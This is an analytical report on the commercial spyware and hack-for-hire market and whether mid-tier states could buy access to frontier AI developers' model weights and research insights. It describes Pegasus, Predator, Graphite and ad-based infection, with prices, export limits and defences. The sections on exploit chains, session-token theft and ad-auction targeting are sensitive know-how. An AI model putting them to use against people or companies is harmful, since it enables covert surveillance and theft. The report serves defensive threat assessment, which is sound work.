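# Commercial spyware and hack-for-hire: what mid-tier states can buy against AI developers

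## What is for sale, who buys it and what an AI developer has to protect

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell, normally to governments, for secretly taking over a phone or computer and copying its contents. It is the best-known product of a wider market in which governments pay private firms and individuals for ways into other people's devices and accounts. The sellers include the Israeli firm NSO Group, whose Pegasus software infects phones; Paragon, which makes a rival product called Graphite; Indian firms that break into email accounts for hire; and brokers who trade in software flaws. Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped the spyware trade for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries.

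Most of the known victims are journalists, dissidents and politicians. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, is a different sort of target. It has to protect its trained models, which are very large files on guarded servers, and what its employees know and write to each other. It is an open question whether a government without a strong hacking service of its own can buy access to either, and the answer depends a good deal on what it buys.

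### Four kinds of purchase

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has divided what is for sale into off-the-shelf "hacking-as-a-service" and "hackers-for-hire", according to IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says*. Two categories are too coarse for this report, which uses four, based on who holds the skill, who carries out the break-in and what the buyer still has when the contract ends.

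A government can license a product. The vendor's engineers find or buy vulnerabilities (flaws in software), write the exploits (code that uses a flaw to gain access) and repair the system whenever a phone maker fixes a flaw it relies on. The customer's officers pick the target and launch the attack, so they need training on the vendor's system but not the ability to build one. When the contract ends, the customer keeps the data it has copied but soon loses the ability to copy more, because nobody replaces the exploits that stop working.

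A state can hire operators. The standard example is Project Raven, an Emirati programme that employed former US intelligence personnel. The operators supply the skill and break into targets the state chooses. While they stay, the state has something close to its own hacking service, with people who can explore a network, notice an opening and change the plan. If they leave, the state keeps the tools and servers it paid for and whatever its own staff learned from working beside them.

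A state can buy hacking as a finished service, known as hack-for-hire. The client names a person, and a firm breaks into that person's accounts or devices and hands over what it finds. The firm supplies both the skill and the labour, so the client gets the stolen material but does not learn how to repeat the operation.

A state can also buy an exploit on its own from a broker, a company that acquires exploits from researchers and resells them to governments or spyware vendors. The most prized exploits use zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The buyer does not have to find the flaw, but it still needs considerable skill to deliver the exploit, write the program that stays on the machine afterwards, and run the operation. It often has to combine the exploit with others as well, because no single flaw gives full control of a modern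 device. The buyer keeps the code for good, but the code loses most of its value once the maker issues a fix and users install it.

A bare exploit is useless to a state with no engineers, and hiring a hack-for-hire firm adds little except some deniability if a state already has good ones. In practice, buyers mix these options, and a government might well buy exploits for its hired foreigners to use.

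According to the IET account, the NCSC also judged commercial products to be as effective as some state-built tools. That seems plausible, but the comparison covers only tools. A spyware licence gives the buyer the contents of a phone, but not a person who can get from that phone into a company's servers. Of the four purchases, only hired operators clearly provide such a person. A hack-for-hire firm might in principle, although these firms usually break into email accounts.

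### The buyers

The most recent official figure, from the NCSC in April 2026, is about 100 countries, more than half of the world's governments. The NCSC's 2023 figure was 80. El Español's *Reino Unido alerta al mundo* (2026) and UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies* both took the newer number from Politico, so they count as one report. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023.

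The NCSC's figure rose by a quarter in three years. Some of that is probably growth, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2023 figure covered countries that had bought intrusion software at any point in the previous ten years, and it included hired hackers as well as products. The 2026 press accounts refer to countries that have such tools. Outsiders also cannot check either figure country by country. The 2023 assessment drew partly on classified intelligence, along with industry, academic and open sources, The Record reported.

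Not all of these 100 governments are after trade secrets. The Record's account of the 2023 assessment says that some bought the tools for legitimate law enforcement, while others used them against journalists, activists, political opponents and foreign officials. According to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*, the NCSC now also sees bankers and wealthy executives among the targets. This suggests that at least some users of these tools have started to pick people for their money or position in business. But a government may have political reasons to spy on a banker, and targeting bankers and executives is still some way from targeting researchers at an AI company.

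The buyers considered here are mid-tier states, meaning governments that have money or motive for cyber espionage but whose own hacking services are well below those of the leading powers. They fall into two rather different groups.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich but have comparatively little homegrown hacking skill. The evidence about their skill is mostly indirect. Both have bought tools abroad, and the Emirates has also recruited people there, as one would expect of governments that could not develop them at home. But a service that has bought for a decade also learns, so the skill gap may be narrower now than when the best-known purchases took place.

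North Korea and Iran are close to the reverse, since they are under sanctions and have hackers of their own. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) lists both of them beside China and Russia as "persistent and highly capable adversaries" of the United Kingdom. One could argue from that description that they are mid-tier only by comparison with the most capable states, but they are still relevant here because the market matters to them in a different way. Sanctions shut them out of its licensed part, and they need it less because they can already run operations. The NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* describes one such operation, in which Iranian state actors used malware called CHOSEN BRICK against dissidents, activists and journalists. A government like that might want to buy a better exploit rather than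 a console with a help desk.

### Weights and insights

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now dated, but a thief who copies the weights still gets the model without paying to develop it.

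According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the model's structure before training begins. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and said the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The model then runs with none of the developer's restrictions and with nobody monitoring its use, which is presumably a large part of the appeal for a government that doesn't want an American company to read its requests. RAND also noted that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked beyond recall, pointing to a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

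Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND argued makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Even RAND's second-lowest standard of defence requires a developer to keep weights only on servers, not laptops, so a government that takes over an employee's phone will not find the model there.

It may find what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. The paper extends RAND's earlier work to cover them. Some insights concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make the finished model run faster. An insight can be a tuning trick that someone could explain in a few sentences of conversation, or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

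Such knowledge is valuable. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain per year without extra chips. In their comparison, a thief who steals weights gets one model that is ready to run, while one who steals an insight gets no model but can apply the insight to every model it trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

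A stolen recipe is only valuable to someone who trains models and has enough computing power, data and engineering talent to follow it. This is where mid-tier states differ most from China. The Emirates train their own models and could use a good insight, but North Korea would struggle to because it is short of advanced chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use an insight could still sell it or pass it to somebody better equipped. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other laboratories discover them independently.

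Insights, though, attract spyware buyers less for their value than because they are held in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study, which drew on 20 experts, observed that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism (part of the design underlying most current language models) could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Spyware on a phone could listen in on many calls.

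### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

Judging whether a purchase is enough requires a measure of how strong the attacker and the defence are. The usual one comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the 2026 study reproduces it unchanged. It sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level covers operations roughly as capable as those described below, or less capable, and the budget is for a single operation.

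| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
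| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information-security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other trades | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
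| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The levels are expert judgements, and RAND described them as thresholds along a continuum. They grade operations, not countries. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities.

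A mid-tier state fits the table badly because it can have the budget of OC4 but the staff of OC3 or less. Ten million dollars is not much to a Gulf treasury, and any government can give its own hackers legal cover at home, but a mid-tier state may lack the hundred experienced people and the infrastructure. Buying tools and services is an attempt to make up for what is missing by spending money, and it is not obvious how far that works. Three mediocre officers with an excellent exploit are more capable than an ordinary OC2 operation but less capable than an OC4 one.

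RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to increasingly capable types of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by the leading cyber institutions. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that one could plausibly claim such a system stops most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

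A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a company to aim for level 4 on weights while staying at level 2 on insights, if it thinks attackers are likelier to go for the weights. This choice also has practical advantages, because by their account the restrictions become noticeable at level 3 and reshape how an organisation works at levels 4 and 5, with limits on travel, remote work and what researchers may tell each other. But it leaves weaker defences around the insights, which employees carry on their phones and in their heads.

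### Four questions

Whether a mid-tier state can reach a frontier AI developer therefore breaks down into four questions:

- Can the state buy the tool, or the people, at all?
- May it aim what it has bought at a company in the United States, given the conditions that sellers and their governments attach?
- Does the attack reach the right person or machine?
- Can the buyer get from there to the weights?

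A buyer who wants the weights needs the answer to every question to be yes, but one who wants algorithmic insights sometimes needs only the first three, because the right person's phone may already hold those insights.

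## How commercial spyware takes over a phone or computer

More is publicly known about spyware licences than about the other three purchases. Most of that evidence concerns phones and three products: Pegasus from NSO Group, Predator from a group of linked companies called Intellexa, and Graphite from Paragon. Spyware for laptops and desktops gets less attention but matters at least as much for this report, because an AI developer's staff do most of their work on laptops.

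### What the customer receives

The customer gets servers, a console from which its officers start attacks and read the results, and help from the vendor's engineers. The best evidence of this comes from Intellexa, whose documents have leaked several times. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, cites a leaked 2021 proposal that covered comprehensive training and round-the-clock technical support. A former employee of Cytrox, the subsidiary that developed Predator, has described a training centre in Athens for operators. Vögele used import and export records to trace deliveries through a group of companies with Czech links, and at least one shipment went directly to the end user.

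The buyer still has to supply a few officers to be trained, the target's phone number or another identifier, and someone who understands the material the spyware collects. A police analyst who can follow a dissident's chats may well miss the importance of a remark about training data.

The buyer also gives up some secrecy. Vögele writes that spyware vendors appear to be able to see at least part of their customers' operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* describes leaked documents and footage, shared by Amnesty International, that show Intellexa had deep visibility into live surveillance. A government that used such a system on an AI researcher might therefore reveal its interest to the vendor. But vendors don't fully control how customers use their products. The chief executive of Memento Labs, an Italian vendor, said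 one client kept using products it should have retired.

### Getting the attack to the device

The simplest way to deliver spyware is to send the target a link. The Hacker News (2025) reported an attempt against a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province, who received a link on WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty attributed the attempt to Predator spyware because the link's server behaved in a way characteristic of Predator and the one-time link resembled earlier Predator links. This evidence doesn't identify the customer, and Pakistan has dismissed the allegation. This method needs a plausible pretext, and a wary engineer may not open the link.

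A zero-click message avoids that problem by exploiting a flaw in code that the phone runs automatically when data arrives, for instance to prepare a preview. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines infected devices, dates such attacks on iPhones to 2016 or earlier. Several reportedly went through iMessage, which comes installed on every iPhone. Apple historically restricted some iMessage components less strictly than other apps. Pegasus has repeatedly infected phones this way. According to Vögele, no such case had been confirmed for Predator as of December 2025.

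Predator's customers have had other ways to infect a phone without getting its owner to click a link, including network injection, in which someone who controls part of the connection between the phone and the internet answers an ordinary web request with a malicious page. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported that a device on an Egyptian mobile network had redirected the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a politician who planned to run for president, to a Predator site. The method is convenient for a government that spies at home, because it can pressure its own telephone companies. It is much less useful against someone who lives in San Francisco, except when that person travels.

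Online advertising is a newer route, and it works across borders. The leaked Intellexa documents describe a system called Aladdin, in which viewing an advertisement is enough to infect the device. They show what the company had designed, but not that anyone was infected. Evidence of real use came in October 2026, when Citizen Lab published an investigation of a technique it calls AdFection.

Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* describes how an Israeli company, Discover-Tech, used online advertisements to infect chosen devices. Whenever a web page or app has space for an advertisement, an automatic auction gives bidders details about the device, such as its advertising identifier, internet address and location. Discover-Tech placed advertisements containing a short script that contacted the company's server. The server sent an empty reply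 to most viewers' devices, but sent a chosen target's device code that led to infection. Customers picked targets by advertising identifier, cookie or internet address. The advertisement could load in the background without appearing on the screen.

Network logs from the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera show contact first with Discover-Tech's servers, then with a server that assessed the device, and then with a command server. The press accounts agree that the operation involved at least 45 devices in 2024 and 2025. Clubic describes these devices as targeted, while ABC Color's *Denuncian espionaje a periodistas con anuncios de internet distribuidos también en España* (2026) describes them as attacked and infected. The devices were apparently Windows computers, according to *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung*. Citizen Lab also recovered a spyware file from a Windows computer and attributes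 it with high confidence to Candiru, an Israeli-founded vendor now called Integrity Labs.

There is less evidence that phones were targeted. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* reports a link between the advertising platform and Bindecy, which specialises in zero-click exploits for mobile devices, so phones may well have been targets too. Citizen Lab analysed about 4 billion auction records and found Discover-Tech's advertisements on nearly 200,000 sites and apps, and on NATO and United Nations networks. ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Discover-Tech also aimed advertisements at staff of the chip designers Nvidia and Arm. These advertisements do not prove that any device on those networks or at those companies was infected.

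Google and the industry body IAB Europe have since removed Discover-Tech from their lists of approved vendors. That stops one company, but ad auctions still deliver advertisers' code to people's devices. Employers can reduce the risk by blocking ads on the laptops they manage, but they have less control over employees' own phones.

### The exploit chain and the implant

However it is delivered, the attack must get past several layers of protection. The first exploit uses a flaw in an app, often in code that handles images or web pages, to make the app run the attacker's instructions. This is called code execution. It achieves little by itself on a modern phone because the operating system confines each app to its own area, so a hijacked browser cannot read the messages in another app.

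A second exploit therefore breaks out of the app's confinement, and another typically takes control of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what each program can access. The attacker can then install the implant and give it permissions that no ordinary app has. Encryption in a messaging app no longer protects the messages, because the implant can read them after the phone decrypts them.

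The chain fails if any part fails. An exploit for one software version may not work on the next, so the vendor needs to identify the device exactly before sending the valuable parts. The assessing server in Al Jazeera's logs fits this pattern. Checking first also makes it harder for researchers to obtain the exploits, because their test machines receive nothing.

Once installed, the implant contacts a command server, collects instructions and sends back data. Vendors usually route this traffic through several servers, so an investigator who traces the phone's connections finds a rented machine rather than the government customer. Predator's implant is modular, according to Vögele, and operators can add functions remotely without breaking in again.

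### What the implant can read

Spyware on a phone gives its operator access to nearly everything. According to Vögele, Predator can reach the microphone, the camera and all the data on the device, including contacts, messages and photographs. Pegasus has comparable access and can also track the phone's location. A live microphone also picks up conversations that were never written down.

The case of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament, shows how this can expose an institution as well as a person. Citizen Lab's *Publications* page describes how attackers hacked his phone with Pegasus while he was serving on the parliamentary committee that investigated Pegasus and similar spyware. They could have had access to confidential documents and the committee's deliberations, though forensic traces seldom show which files an operator opened. A hacked phone would create much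 the same risk for a researcher who uses it to discuss experiments in a work chat.

A phone implant can copy documents stored on the phone and passwords typed into it. To get documents from a company's server, the operator would have to request them using the phone's stored access, and the company may notice or refuse the request.

### What ends the access

Many modern phone implants run only in the device's memory, so a restart removes them. Vendors struggle to make implants survive a restart on a well-protected phone, and Intellexa has charged extra for ones that do. A restart interrupts the spying but doesn't prevent reinfection. A customer with a working zero-click exploit can attack again the same day, while one who relies on a link has to get the target to click again.

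Installing a software update normally restarts the phone. If the update also fixes one of the flaws in the chain, the attacker can't use that chain to get back in until the spyware vendor replaces the broken part. Engadget's *Apple sends spyware warnings to iPhone users in 100 countries* (2025) quotes Apple as saying that mercenary spyware attacks often have a "short shelf life".

If an attack is discovered and researchers recover the exploit, the phone maker can fix the flaw for every user. One careless attack may therefore disable the product for all the vendor's customers, which gives the vendor a reason to ration its best exploits.

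### Pegasus, Predator and Graphite

Once installed, the three phone products read much the same data. They differ mainly in how they get in and who is known to have bought them. The evidence on Paragon's Graphite dates mostly from 2025. That January, WhatsApp said it had notified about 90 users whom Paragon's customers had targeted. Some months later, Citizen Lab found Graphite on the iPhones of two journalists whom Apple had warned on 29 April. A zero-click iMessage attack had delivered it. Italy's government has acknowledged using Graphite but denied spying on journalists with it.

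The customer lists vary in quality. NSO's lawyers named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan at the WhatsApp trial, and Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert* relays a report that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office bought access to Pegasus in 2019. Vögele mostly infers Predator's customers from servers and internet traffic that analysts associate with operators in a country. That method shows suspected use but seldom identifies the agency responsible.

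| Product | Documented delivery | Known or suspected customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus (NSO Group) | Zero-click messages, including through iMessage and WhatsApp; links in earlier attacks | Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, named by NSO's lawyers; Germany, according to press reports |
| Predator (Intellexa) | Links; network injection; advertising in leaked documents | Suspected operators in more than a dozen countries, among them Angola, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Oman and Saudi Arabia |
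| Graphite (Paragon) | Zero-click messages through WhatsApp and iMessage | Italy, by its own admission; the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, under a 2024 contract |

Judging by its customers, Predator seems the easiest of the three for a mid-tier state to obtain, but its documented delivery methods are the weakest against a cautious person abroad. Pegasus has the best record of infecting a phone without any action by the owner. Saudi Arabia appears twice in the table, so at least one rich government has probably used more than one supplier.

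### Spyware for computers

According to TechRadar's *Just when we thought targeted ads couldn't get any worse*, the Candiru implant behind the Al Jazeera attacks took files, cookies and saved credentials from computers, recorded keystrokes and screenshots, and could use the microphone and camera. Much of this exists on phones too, but a developer's laptop is also likely to hold source code, notes on experiments and a browser logged in to the company's internal services.

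Some of the cookies are session tokens, which keep a user logged in. A thief who copies one may not need the password or the second login step. Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware* reports that the security firm Confiant found Discover-Tech's advertisements collecting session cookies and login tokens even without any spyware. Those came from the websites and apps that showed the advertisements, so they would not give access to an AI developer's code repository. An implant on the laptop can look for tokens that would, and a thief could use them elsewhere if the company has not tied them to the machine.

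Memento Labs, the successor to the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, sells a Windows product called Dante. The Russian security firm Kaspersky described it in October 2025 after investigating attacks on organisations in Russia, including media outlets, universities and government bodies. The victims received personalised emails with links. Opening a link in Chrome was enough to infect the computer, because the attackers had a zero-day that let them escape the browser's sandbox. Kaspersky found Dante itself in other attacks by what it believed was the same group. The chief executive of Memento Labs then confirmed that one of its government customers had been using an outdated version.

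The Dante attacks matter to AI developers because they targeted organisations whose staff opened routine-looking invitations on work computers. The case also shows a limit of public research, since Kaspersky could connect the code to a vendor but nobody has publicly identified the government that bought it.

Companies can monitor their laptops more closely than their employees' phones. Security software on a managed laptop records which programs start and where they send data, while Apple tightly limits what other companies' software can monitor on an iPhone. A laptop is therefore probably riskier for an attacker to infect than a phone, though it is probably also more valuable.

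### Prices and licence sizes

Vendors sell the capacity to watch a set number of targets at once. A customer with ten places can watch ten phones, and can drop one target to add another. Some contracts also limit the total number of attacks during the contract.

NSO's prices emerged in 2025 at the trial of a lawsuit by WhatsApp, which later led to a court order barring NSO from attacking WhatsApp. An NSO executive testified that between 2018 and 2020, European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to target 15 phones at a time. "Covert vectors", presumably ways to break in without the target noticing, cost about $1 million more.

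The New York Times published a leaked 2021 proposal that Intellexa had addressed to Ukraine, and in 2024 Google's threat analysts described a later leaked offer for a smaller package.

| Offer | Basic price | Simultaneous targets | Price per place | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, European governments, 2018–2020 | $7 million | 15 | About $470,000 | About $1 million for covert vectors |
| Predator, proposal to Ukraine, 2021 | €13.6 million for the first year | 20, with 400 attempts on domestic numbers | €680,000 | €3.5 million to attack foreign numbers |
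| Predator, smaller package with one-click delivery | €8 million | 10 | €800,000 | €3 million to survive a restart; €1.2 million for five more countries |

The packages differ in delivery, support and term, so the price per place is only a rough guide. Intellexa's is higher than NSO's, even though its smaller package required a click from the target. Intellexa's offers may have included things NSO charged for separately, or its opening price may have left room for bargaining.

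For a government that wants to spy on an American company, the surcharges matter more than the basic price. In both Intellexa offers, the basic price covered phones in the customer's own country, and phones elsewhere cost extra. Some sellers exclude American numbers altogether, so paying more would not help.

A licence would use up most of the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and it would pay only for getting into the device. The cost per operation falls if the buyer uses the licence for many operations, as police and intelligence services normally do.

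The figures are also getting old, and current licences probably cost more than those in the table. Vögele thinks the cost of exploits has probably risen, especially for iPhones, and cites brokers who have advertised up to $20 million for a single way into a current phone. Vendors can charge less than that only because they sell the same access to several customers.

### The Serbian infections of 2026

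The most recent detailed evidence of Pegasus in use comes from Serbia. Citizen Lab, Amnesty's Security Lab and the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, published their results together on 2 September 2026. SHARE counted at least 14 people targeted ahead of local elections in March, most of them from the student protest movement and civil society. Apple's warnings had prompted the investigation.

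The organisations confirmed fewer infections than targets. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) covers one student's iPhone. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Amnesty confirmed a new version of NoviSpy, another spyware program, on two more devices. KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026) states that all 14 targets had infected phones, but the forensic work had not confirmed that many. Citizen Lab had not finished analysing the other phones, so some of them may also have been infected.

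*Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab found traces of infection from December 2025 and January 2026 on the student's phone. The attack came through iMessage and required no click. Citizen Lab believed that Apple had already fixed the flaw in iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025, so the phone was most likely running older software. If so, an update at any time in the previous eight months would have blocked this exploit.

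Pegasus may still be able to enter up-to-date phones. A vendor has good reason to use an old exploit where it is enough and to save newer ones for better-protected targets. But the case suggests that an employer who insists on prompt updates rules out some of the cheaper exploits and forces an attacker to risk a more valuable one.

On 19 October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) added a more prominent victim, concluding with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the students, was hacked with Pegasus during 2026. For Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption, the evidence was an Apple warning, and the analysis of his phone was still under way.

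It is less certain who did it. Starks notes that investigators rarely identify the operator of Pegasus. NSO says it sells only to government agencies for use against serious crime and terrorism, and the choice of victims points towards Serbia's own authorities. They did not immediately comment on the rector's case and have denied responsibility for earlier attacks.

The NoviSpy infections are easier to attribute. One followed the seizure of a student's phone during police questioning, and both SHARE and Amnesty consider the Serbian authorities the likely source. Installing spyware by hand needs no zero-click exploit and costs far less than Pegasus, but it requires physical control of the phone. A foreign government could hardly get hold of an employee's phone in California, though it might at its own border.

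### Apple's warnings and Lockdown Mode

Apple sends its threat notifications in batches. It warned users in 100 countries in April 2025, in 110 on 13 August 2026, and in 99 in a round that began around 30 October 2026, so the country counts show no trend. They cover the countries where recipients were, not the governments doing the spying, and Apple does not publish how many people it warns.

Other signs suggest that August was unusual. *‘Unprecedented’ number of Apple users received recent spyware alert, say investigators*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by the Ghanaian Times, reports that the helpline of the digital rights group Access Now received 30% to 40% more requests than it normally does after a round of warnings. The director of its investigators thought Apple's new way of alerting people could explain part of the increase. Since the start of the year, the warning has appeared on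 the phone's lock screen and in its settings, where it is hard to overlook. The recipients included a Ukrainian soldier, who said he knew of others in the military who had received it.

German politicians were among those warned in the autumn. Cybernews' *Mysteriöse iPhone-Malware alarmiert deutsche Politiker* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) knew of notifications from 29 October onwards, but did not know whether they indicated successful infections or only attempts. The BSI advised recipients to assume the worst. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, confirmed the warnings and, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *ARD* (2026), called it purely speculative to say what was behind them.

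The Financial Times reported that the attackers had used a zero-click flaw and needed only a phone number, which would fit earlier Pegasus and Graphite attacks. But Soha (2026) noted in early November that Apple had not confirmed this, and nobody had published a technical analysis of the affected devices. Smalley (2026), in *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, quotes the researcher Costin Raiu, who had so far seen nothing in the logs that would identify the attacker. IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026) points out that there is also no evidence linking this to the advertising attacks on Al Jazeera.

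An Apple warning is good evidence that somebody with expensive tools singled out the recipient. Engadget's *Apple sends out warnings to targets of mercenary spyware attacks* (2026) reports that Apple calls these warnings high-confidence alerts but concedes that it cannot be certain. A warning does not prove that the attack worked, and it does not show which product was used or which government was behind it. Because Apple keeps its detection methods secret to stop attackers from adapting to them, outsiders cannot work out how often it is wrong. The lack of a warning proves very little, because Apple can only report what it detects.

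Apple advises people who receive one of its threat notifications to switch on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables some of the phone's functions. It blocks most message attachments, FaceTime calls, invitations to Apple services and shared photo albums, and it restricts some web technologies. The mode is meant to stop the phone from automatically processing material sent by strangers, which zero-click attacks depend on. The web restrictions also make attacks that use a link harder.

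Lockdown Mode appears to work well. Apple knows of no successful hack of a device with it switched on, according to РБК-Україна's *ЗСУ отримали попередження Apple про шпигунські атаки*, which relays TechCrunch. But Apple would not know about hacks that went undetected. Presumably few people use the setting, so vendors may not have had much reason to work on defeating it. An AI developer could require it on the phones of its most exposed staff with little drawback beyond some inconvenience. The setting exists for iPhones, iPads and Macs, so it would not protect a Windows laptop.

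## Limits that sellers and governments place on the buyer

Lockdown Mode and prompt updates protect a phone whether the attacker rents its spyware or writes its own, but only a state that rents also needs the continuing permission of others. The vendor can refuse a target or switch the system off, the vendor's home government can withhold an export licence, and the United States can punish vendors and their owners. These limits matter to an AI developer only if they stop a paying customer from targeting people who work for an American company, and some of them have already failed to protect American diplomats.

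### Export licences

NSO, Candiru and Paragon all started in Israel, where a vendor needs a licence from the Ministry of Defense to sell spyware abroad. The ministry decides which governments may buy and can also restrict whom they spy on. After Russia learned that Estonia was trying to obtain Pegasus, the ministry barred Estonia from using it against Russian phone numbers, and later blocked the sale altogether. Israel presumably wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia. It depends far more on the United States, so it seems very unlikely that Israel would knowingly license a Gulf state to spy on a company in California.

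But the ministry approves customers before they choose which phones to target. Israel's licensing system didn't stop someone from infecting the phones of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and his defence and interior ministers with Pegasus. Infobae's *Un nuevo informe señala a Marruecos por espiar con Pegasus* (2026) reports that the Spanish government has never directly accused Morocco, and that the investigating judge blamed the case's failure on Israel's lack of cooperation.

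Licensing policy also changes with diplomacy. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut its list of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. A government can therefore lose its supplier at short notice. It is unclear how strictly Israel has applied the shorter list.

A vendor may also be able to export from a second country. Bulgaria licensed Circles BG, a Sofia subsidiary of the Israeli spyware group NSO, to sell interception systems and phone-tracking tools to intelligence services in Azerbaijan, Serbia, Malaysia and Mexico, according to Business Novinite's *България е одобрила продажбата на шпионски софтуер за Сърбия и Мексико*, which relays a Politico report on findings by Human Rights Watch. The exports took place between 2018 and 2023, and the findings don't suggest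 that anyone broke the law or misused the equipment. Through its subsidiary, NSO could apply for export licences in the European Union as well as in Israel.

### The block on American numbers

NSO has long claimed that Pegasus is designed not to target US phone numbers. Tsai's *NSO Group Acquired* quotes TechCrunch's explanation that NSO probably wanted to protect its chances of entering the American market. If so, the block is a business decision that the company could reverse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that NSO had shown the FBI a version called Phantom that could attack American numbers.

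NSO's block on American phone numbers failed to protect some American officials in 2021. In December of that year, Reuters reported that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it. TechCrunch puts the number of officials targeted at about a dozen. Their phones had foreign numbers, so a filter for the American country code did not stop the attack. After the hacks, NSO said it had no indication that the attacker had used its tools, but it cut off the customers concerned while it investigated.

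An AI developer's employees would be exposed in the same way if they had foreign numbers, as staff at an office in Zurich or Tokyo normally would. A researcher who only visits those places usually keeps an American number, which Pegasus should be unable to target. This protection also works only if the attack starts from a phone number. Discover-Tech's advertising attacks did not, and a work laptop has no number to block. A vendor that wanted to exclude Americans from such attacks would have to filter by location or network, which is less reliable because people travel and use VPNs.

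### Predator links for members of Congress

No comparable block seems to have existed for Predator. In October 2023, Amnesty International reported that an account on X had spent several months posting Predator links in public replies to politicians, officials and journalists, including members of the US Congress. Amnesty linked the campaign to Vietnamese interests and thought the person behind the account was probably working for Vietnam's authorities. It inferred this from the choice of targets and other evidence, which do not prove who gave the orders.

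Nobody has shown that the links infected any member of Congress. Each target would have had to click, and the links were posted publicly, where researchers could find them. As far as anyone knows, the politicians avoided infection because the delivery method was clumsy. A customer with a zero-click exploit would not have needed them to click.

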